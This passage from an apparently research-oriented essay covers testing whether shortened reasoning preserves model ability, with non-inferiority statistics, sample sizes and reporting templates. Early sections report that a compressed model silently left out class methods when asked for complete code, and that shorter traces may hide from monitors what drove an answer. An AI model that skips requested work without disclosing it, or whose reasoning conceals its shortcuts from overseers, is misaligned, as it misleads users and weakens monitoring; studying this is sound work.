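None of this isolates the effect of compression, but the first warning sign is relevant to it. If a model can work out an answer without writing the steps, developers can shorten its reasoning with no loss of accuracy, but the written reasoning need not contain whatever led to the answer. Unchanged accuracy after compression is therefore no evidence that the shorter trace is still useful to a monitor.

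### Shortcuts

A model trained to reason more briefly can keep its mathematics score and still become less thorough elsewhere. In *Side effects of length penalty in RL*, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the 2025 AIME held up during training with a length penalty. The researchers then gave the model a text of about 2,500 tokens containing one misspelling, "independant", and asked it to count the spelling errors.

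The original model was right in 94% of 100 attempts, usually because it checked the text word by word. The compressed model was right in 84%. In half of its failures, it checked the text paragraph by paragraph and found no errors. It chose this approach at the start of its reasoning, so the training affected how it planned the task as well as how it worded each step. Telling the model to think step by step restored the word-by-word check.

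The second example is more worrying for programmers. The task was to turn one method (a named block of code) of a class into a separate function and return the complete code. The most compressed version of the model often made the change correctly but stopped copying the class at the point where the method had been. Anyone who replaced the old file with this output would lose the methods that came after that point.

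None of the missing methods needed changes. When the researchers reordered the code so that a later method needed a change, the model included that method and its performance recovered fully. They conclude that the model does the essential work and skips the copying. But the request was for complete code, and a language model that read the reasoning could not detect that the model had decided to leave methods out. The more frequent admissions in the hint test therefore do not mean that the model generally discloses its shortcuts.

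Ordinary conversation changed much less. On 100 real chat requests, a judge found similar rates of confident false statements, confusion, rude tone and unsuitable amounts of information in answers from models trained with and without the penalty. With only 100 requests, small differences could have gone unnoticed.

### Code that passes its tests

Two programs can pass the same tests but differ in how secure and easy to maintain they are. Sonar, which sells software for finding security and maintenance problems in code, ran GPT-5 at four reasoning-effort settings on over 4,400 Java tasks and analysed the resulting code with its own product.

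GPT-5 passed about 75% of the tasks at minimal effort, 80% at low, and 82% at both medium and high. Going from high to medium therefore cost almost nothing in accuracy, while going to minimal lost about 7 points. The quality of the code changed in both directions:

| | Minimal effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Issues per passing task | 3.90 | 5.50 |
| Share of bugs in the most severe class | about 8% | about 3% |

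At high effort, the model wrote more code, with about as many issues per line, so each program had more issues in total. But fewer of its bugs were severe. The share of bugs caused by basic mistakes in the order of operations halved, while the share caused by parts of a program running at the same time nearly doubled. Sonar attributes that increase to more ambitious designs.

Security followed a similar pattern. At higher effort, GPT-5 almost stopped writing code with the common and dangerous flaws that let an attacker read forbidden files or insert commands. However, its code more often failed to handle file and network errors properly, or to check that it had connected to the genuine server.

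Many of these figures are shares of all bugs or vulnerabilities, so they don't show how common each type is per program. Issues per program rose by 41% between minimal and high effort. If bugs rose at the same rate, a type whose share halved became only about 30% less common per program, while a type whose share doubled became almost three times as common.

Less reasoning thus gave shorter programs with fewer issues, but more of the bugs were severe, and the flaws included more of the kinds that attackers commonly exploit. A compression study that reports only pass@1 would miss all of these changes. Sonar has a commercial interest in showing that generated code needs checking at every setting, and the results cover only one language and a model from 2025. They also come from changing an effort setting, so they do not show how training for brevity would affect the code.

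## What would a convincing domain-by-domain test look like?

A convincing test would show that any loss of ability in each domain is smaller than a limit chosen beforehand. Medical researchers use this approach to show that a cheaper drug is not much worse than the standard one. Compression studies usually just compare scores before and after compression, often on a few hundred tasks or fewer, which can reveal a large loss but cannot rule out a small one.

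### Before the first run

The tester needs a matched baseline. If the compression involved training, the tester also needs a version of the model that had the same extra training without a length penalty.

Small differences in grading can outweigh the effect of compression. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, studied quantised models, which store their weights with fewer bits. Changing only the rule for extracting the answer from the output raised one model's GSM8K score from 23.2% to 56.6%.

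Shorter reasoning may also change how a model presents its answer, so testers should count missing answers separately from wrong ones. In *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models*, Manik and Wang (2026) ran seven open models on the same 238 questions from each of four tests. Some apparent failures, especially by Phi-4-Reasoning, were responses from which the software could not extract a final answer. Testers should also check the questions. In Manik and Wang's first version of a multiple-choice truthfulness test, the right option was A in all 500 selected questions, so a model that always chose A would have scored 100%.

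The tester then lists the domains and sets a margin for each, meaning the largest acceptable loss. With a margin of 2 points, a fall from 70% to just over 68% is acceptable. The list should include out-of-domain tests, and the margin can be smaller where mistakes have serious consequences. Singh audited 16 published claims that a quantised model was about as good as the original and found none with a margin stated in advance.

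*Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) shows why it matters when the margin is chosen. It used a margin of 3 points on 542 programming tasks and acknowledges choosing it after seeing the data. Two of the three model sizes with reported results missed the usual 5% threshold, both at 5.1%, and a slightly wider margin would have let both pass.

A test across programming languages should use the same tasks and hidden tests in every language, as *Multi-LCB* does. Otherwise, a larger loss in Rust than in Python may only mean that the Rust problems were harder.

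### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

An ordinary significance test checks whether the results would be surprising if the two models were equally good. With few tasks, even a sizeable difference is unsurprising. If the original model solves 70 of 100 tasks and the compressed model solves 68, the difference is not significant, but the true loss could easily be 5 points or more.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, describe a test that counts only the tasks that the original model solved and the compressed model did not (losses), or the reverse (gains). If ability is unchanged, each of these tasks is equally likely to be a loss or a gain. The test can therefore detect small declines. In one example, it gave strong evidence that a drop of 0.79 points was real. But if it detects no decline, the reason may be that there were too few tasks.

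A non-inferiority test starts from the opposite assumption, that the loss is at least as large as the margin, and requires the data to rule this out:

1. For each task, subtract the compressed model's score from the original's. The difference *d* is 1 for a lost task, −1 for a gained one and 0 for the rest.
2. Average the differences over all *N* tasks to get the measured loss, and compute their standard deviation *s*.
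3. Calculate an upper bound on the true loss:

$$U = \bar d + 1.645\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{N}}$$

4. If *U* is below the margin, conclude that the loss is acceptably small. If not, the test has not shown preservation.

The factor 1.645 sets the one-sided error at 5%, so a model whose true loss equals the margin would wrongly pass about 5% of the time. The table applies both kinds of test to invented results, with a margin of 2 points.

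| Tasks | Lost | Gained | Measured loss | Upper bound | Significant loss? | Shown to be under 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 4 | 2.0 points | 7.2 points | No | No |
| 1,550 | 85 | 70 | 1.0 points | 2.3 points | No | No |
| 1,550 | 80 | 75 | 0.3 points | 1.6 points | No | Yes |
| 15,500 | 840 | 710 | 0.8 points | 1.3 points | Yes | Yes |

A study that found 85 tasks lost and 70 gained could truthfully report no significant difference, even though a loss of more than 2 points would remain plausible. With ten times as many tasks and the same proportions lost and gained, the loss would be statistically significant but clearly within the 2-point margin.

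Inconclusive results are common. Singh collected 1,707 published comparisons between quantised models and their originals. For older models quantised by volunteers, 69% of the comparisons were inconclusive, meaning that they neither detected a loss nor ruled out a difference of 2 points. For newer models from one company, 78% were inconclusive.

### How many tasks are enough?

The number of tasks needed for a margin *m* is

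$$N = \left(\frac{(1.645 + 0.842)\,s}{m}\right)^2$$

The 0.842 gives the test 80% power, meaning that a model with no true loss would pass 80% of the time.

If the two models answer different tasks, *s*² is 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is their accuracy. At 70% accuracy, that is 0.42, and a 2-point margin requires about 6,500 tasks per model. If both models answer the same tasks and the tester compares their results task by task, *s*² is roughly the share of tasks that only one model solves. Kübler and colleagues give about 10% as typical for models optimised to run faster or more cheaply. At that rate, the test requires about 1,550 tasks.

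| Margin | Unpaired, 70% accuracy | Paired, 10% of outcomes change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 26,000 | 6,200 |
| 2 points | 6,500 | 1,550 |
| 3 points | 2,900 | 690 |
| 5 points | 1,040 | 250 |

Pairing only requires keeping the result for each task, but it is easy to miscalculate how many tasks are needed. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) found that a common shortcut for adapting unpaired formulas halves the number. In one example, the shortcut gave 515 tasks when the correct number was 1,028.

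AIME's 30 problems are far too few. If each model attempted each problem once and 10% of outcomes changed, they could support a margin of about 14 points, and a 2-point margin would need 52 sets of that size. Under the same assumptions, GPQA Diamond's 198 questions could support a margin of 5.6 points, and the 131 problems in *Multi-LCB*'s main comparison could support one of about 7.

These figures may be too low for reasoning models, whose answers vary from run to run. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each task, two runs of it will disagree on 32% of tasks, and the number of tasks needed for a 2-point margin rises to about 4,950. The number also rises if compression causes a small true loss. With a true loss of 1 point and 10% of outcomes changing, a 2-point margin needs about 6,200 tasks.

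Singh used the changes seen in quantised models to estimate how many questions a test needs for a 2-point margin. The typical figure was 749 for GPQA, 1,184 for GSM8K and 2,164 for MMLU, so a harder test does not necessarily need more questions. Singh presents these as sizes for equivalence tests, which must rule out both a loss and a gain of 2 points. By the standard calculation, an unchanged model would pass such a test only about 60% of the time at these sizes. The same sizes do give 80% power for a non-inferiority test, which only has to rule out the loss. That suits compression better because a gain would not be a problem.

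### Several runs per task

Running each task several times reduces the noise from a model's varying answers. It does not reduce the noise from the choice of tasks, since another equally good set might have contained more problems that the compressed model fails. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two. With *K* runs per task, the standard error of the difference between the models is

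$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{V_{\text{task}} + V_{\text{run}}/K}{N}}$$

Suppose the total variance is 0.10, of which 0.08 comes from the runs and 0.02 from the tasks. A 2-point margin then needs 1,550 tasks with one run each, or about 620 tasks with four runs each. The second option needs fewer tasks but more computation, because each model makes 2,480 attempts instead of 1,550, so adding new tasks is better than repeating old ones if new tasks are available. Even with unlimited runs, 30 tasks could not support a margin smaller than about 6 points.

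Running each problem many times helps most when a test is small and the tester also compares results problem by problem. Wang calculates that on HumanEval's 164 problems, a difference must be about 11 points to be statistically significant if each problem is run once and the results aren't paired by problem. Either pairing the results or averaging over many runs reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

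A small sample can exaggerate both the benefit and the harm. In JetBrains' first ten-task trial of the caveman prompt, the saving was 30%, compared with 8.5% in the full test. The mean score in the trial fell from 0.38 to 0.25, a retention ratio of about 0.66, compared with 0.95 in the full test.

### Twelve languages, twelve chances of error

Testing many domains separately creates false alarms. If a tester looks for losses in 12 independent languages and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

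$$1 - 0.95^{12} = 0.46$$

Statisticians have several corrections for this. Each test produces a p-value, the probability of a result at least as bad if there were no loss. Suppose the three lowest p-values are 0.001 for Rust, 0.006 for Go and 0.03 for Scala, and the rest are above 0.1.

- Bonferroni's correction divides 5% by the number of tests, so the threshold is 0.0042 for every language. Only Rust is below it.
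- Holm's method compares the lowest p-value with 0.05/12, the next with 0.05/11 and so on, and stops at the first failure. It also flags only Rust here, but it can flag more than Bonferroni's correction with the same protection against false alarms.
- Benjamini and Hochberg's method limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged languages. It compares the lowest p-value with 0.05 × 1/12, the next with 0.05 × 2/12 and so on, and here it flags Rust and Go.

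Holm's method suits a firm claim that a particular language got worse, while Benjamini and Hochberg's suits a search for languages to test again. Stricter thresholds require more tasks. Kotawala found that Bonferroni's correction for 40 comparisons multiplies the number needed by 2.11.

Claiming that ability is preserved in every language does not require such a correction, because the tester makes the claim only if all 12 non-inferiority tests pass. Adding languages reduces the chance of making a false claim but also the chance of confirming a true one. If each test has 80% power and the results are independent, a model that lost no ability would pass all 12 only 7% of the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 3,500 tasks per language instead of 1,550.

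#### Borrowing information across domains

Another approach is a hierarchical model, a statistical model that estimates all the domains together and pulls noisy results towards the average. In its simplest form, the estimated loss in a domain is

$$\hat\delta_i = w\,\bar d_i + (1-w)\,\bar d, \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \text{SE}_i^2}$$

Here *d̄ᵢ* is the measured loss in that domain, *d̄* is the average over all domains, and *τ* is how much true losses typically vary between domains. Suppose the average loss is 1 point and Rust's measured loss is 5 points, with a standard error of 2. If *τ* is 1 point, *w* is 0.2 and the estimate for Rust is 1.8 points. With four times as many Rust tasks and the same measured loss, the standard error would fall to 1 and the estimate would rise to 3 points.

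This reduces false alarms, but it can also understate a real loss that affects only one language, so a report that uses this method should also give the unadjusted result.

The 12 versions of a problem are also related, so they count as fewer than 12 independent tasks. If each problem appears in *k* languages and the changes have a correlation of *ρ* between languages, the effective number of independent results for estimating the average loss is the total divided by 1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*. With 131 problems, 12 languages and a correlation of 0.5, the 1,572 results are equivalent to about 242 independent ones. Questions from the same subject can be related in the same way. In one of Kotawala's comparisons on MMLU-Pro, allowing for this raised the number of questions required from 432 to 13,621, because the difference between the two models was concentrated in certain subjects.

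### Accuracy–length curves

An accuracy–length curve shows accuracy at many reasoning lengths, whereas a single pair of scores shows it at only one. *LLM Complexity* (2026) plots this curve by forcing the model to answer at several points in the same reasoning trace, between 1,000 and 16,000 tokens, so differences between the points reflect the additional reasoning rather than random variation between samples.

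Drawing this curve for the original model gives a useful benchmark. If the compressed model averages 4,000 tokens but is no more accurate than the original cut off at 4,000, the training has achieved little more than a token limit would.

Yuan and colleagues, who developed LoCo, summarise the curve by the area under it, or AUC. As a share of the largest possible area, this is

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{B_{\max}}\int_0^{B_{\max}} \text{accuracy}(B)\,dB$$

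where *B* is the token limit and *B*_max the largest limit tested. A higher area means better accuracy on average over all the limits, which rewards a model for finishing early as well as for being right.

The area can therefore rise while final accuracy falls. In Yuan and colleagues' tests on the 2025 AIME, TokenSqueeze lowered R1-Distill 7B's accuracy from 37.9% to 35.8% but raised the area from 30.3% to 31.2%. This drop in accuracy is small enough to be noise, but the area could also rise when the loss is real.

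The result also depends on the largest token limit. Suppose the original model is right 80% of the time and always uses 12,000 tokens, the compressed one is right 72% of the time and always uses 4,000, and unfinished answers score 0.

| Largest limit | Area, original | Area, compressed |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 50.0% | 63.0% |
| 128,000 tokens | 72.5% | 69.8% |

The compressed model ranks ahead with the lower limit and behind with the higher one, although neither model has changed. A report should therefore give the final accuracy and the whole curve for each domain, with the area only as a supplement.

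### Token limits and unfinished runs

A tight token limit favours the model that writes less and can even reverse a result. Suppose the original model can solve 80 of 100 tasks but needs more than 8,000 tokens for 12 of them, while the compressed model solves 74, all within 8,000 tokens. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, the original model scores 68 and the compressed model scores 74, so compression seems to add 6 points. With a limit of 32,000, the original model scores 80 and compression lowers the score by 6 points.

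The token budgets that published evaluations usually allow are often too low for current models. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 leading models on seven benchmarks, with five runs per task. On several benchmarks, including tests of advanced mathematics and work in a computer terminal, scores kept rising well beyond those budgets. The researchers recommend reporting performance over a range of budgets and comparing models at the same budgets.

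A test of whether ability survives should use a limit high enough that the original model almost never reaches it. The report should also give the share of responses that reach the limit. If users face a real deadline, performance at that deadline is a separate result.

In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) tested reasoning deadlines on 198 questions from GPQA Diamond and 500 from MMLU-Pro. They ran OpenAI's two gpt-oss models at low, medium and high effort, three times per question, and compared the answers available after 512 reasoning tokens. If a model was still reasoning at that point, they stopped it and took its most probable answer.

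At the 512-token deadline, low and medium effort beat high effort by 3 to 19 points. Most of the advantage came from questions that the lower-effort run had finished and the high-effort run had not. When both were still reasoning, the differences were small and inconsistent. High effort could still be more accurate when the model had time to finish. The lead therefore shows that lower effort gives usable answers sooner, but not that each token of its reasoning is better.

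Carlon and colleagues also instructed Qwen3-14B to reason concisely and prioritise an early usable answer, and ran each MMLU-Pro question eight times. The table shows the change in percentage points compared with ordinary prompting.

| | After 512 tokens | After 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Finished with the right answer | +13.8 | +7.6 |
| Right answer, finished or not | +3.8 | +1.0 (uncertain) |
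| Right answer when neither run had finished | +2.7 | +0.5 (uncertain) |

Here the unfinished reasoning also improved at the earlier deadline, but the overall gain was no longer clear by 2,048 tokens. The measures in the table can make the same instruction look very different, so Carlon and colleagues recommend reporting them separately. Results for unfinished runs need particular care because they cover only the questions that take longest. On GPQA Diamond, fewer than a fifth of Qwen3-14B's ordinary runs were unfinished after 8,192 tokens.

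They also recommend reporting the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. When the gpt-oss models finished at low or medium effort, they gave the correct option a probability below 1 in 10,000 in 21% to 36% of cases, compared with at most 12% for high-effort runs stopped at the same length. Lowering the effort could therefore harm an application that relies on the model's confidence, even if it improves accuracy at the deadline.

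### A reporting template and its cost

A compact report needs one row per domain. The numbers here are invented, with a margin of 2 points and one run per task.

| Domain | Tasks | Accuracy | Lost / gained | Upper bound on loss | Reasoning tokens | Unfinished | Under 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1,550 | 70.0% → 69.7% | 80 / 75 | 1.6 | 8,000 → 4,400 | 2% → 0% | Yes |
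| Python | 1,550 | 75.0% → 75.5% | 74 / 81 | 0.9 | 9,000 → 6,300 | 2% → 1% | Yes |
| Rust | 1,550 | 66.0% → 64.0% | 93 / 62 | 3.3 | 9,500 → 6,500 | 2% → 1% | Not shown |
| Graduate science | 198 | 66.2% → 66.7% | 9 / 10 | 3.1 | 8,800 → 5,900 | 1% → 0% | Not shown |
| Mean | | 69.3% → 69.0% | | | | | |
| Worst: Rust | | −2.0 points | | | | | |

The mean score falls by only 0.3 points, while the Rust score falls by 2.0. The science score rises, but 198 questions are too few to rule out a loss of 2 points.

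Below the table, the report should give the model versions, prompts, effort setting, token limit, graders, number of runs and the date the tester fixed the margins. It should also link to a file with the result for every task, so that others can repeat the paired test. Singh notes that such a file is only a few megabytes for a test of a few thousand questions. None of the 16 claims in the audit came with one for the tasks it relied on.

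In the example with 10,000 and 4,000 reasoning tokens, an original response costs $0.42 and a compressed one $0.18, so a paired test of 1,550 tasks costs $930. Testing 12 languages this way costs about $11,000, or about $25,000 with 3,500 tasks per language, enough to make a pass in all 12 likely. Testing coding agents may not cost much more. JetBrains paid about $106 for 240 runs, and at that rate 1,550 pairs of runs would cost about $1,400. Finding that many good tasks may be harder than paying for the runs, since SkillsBench has only 87.

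On a small budget, the most important steps are to use a matched baseline, set a generous token limit, fix the margin in advance and save the results for each task. Of these, only the generous limit makes the runs noticeably more expensive. The next priority is to test the few domains that matter most to users, including at least one that the compression training did not cover. Testing 250 paired tasks in a domain would cost about $150 and could rule out a loss of 5 points if about 10% of outcomes change.

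Kübler and colleagues suggest saving money by removing tasks whose outcome is unlikely to change. They could cut MMLU-Pro almost in half this way while keeping most of the useful questions. The same loss would then be a larger percentage of the remaining tasks, so the margin has to grow in proportion.

Any money left over is best spent retesting the worst domain on new tasks, so that bad luck in the first set does not affect the second result. Full accuracy–length curves and hierarchical models can wait until there is enough data to make them informative.
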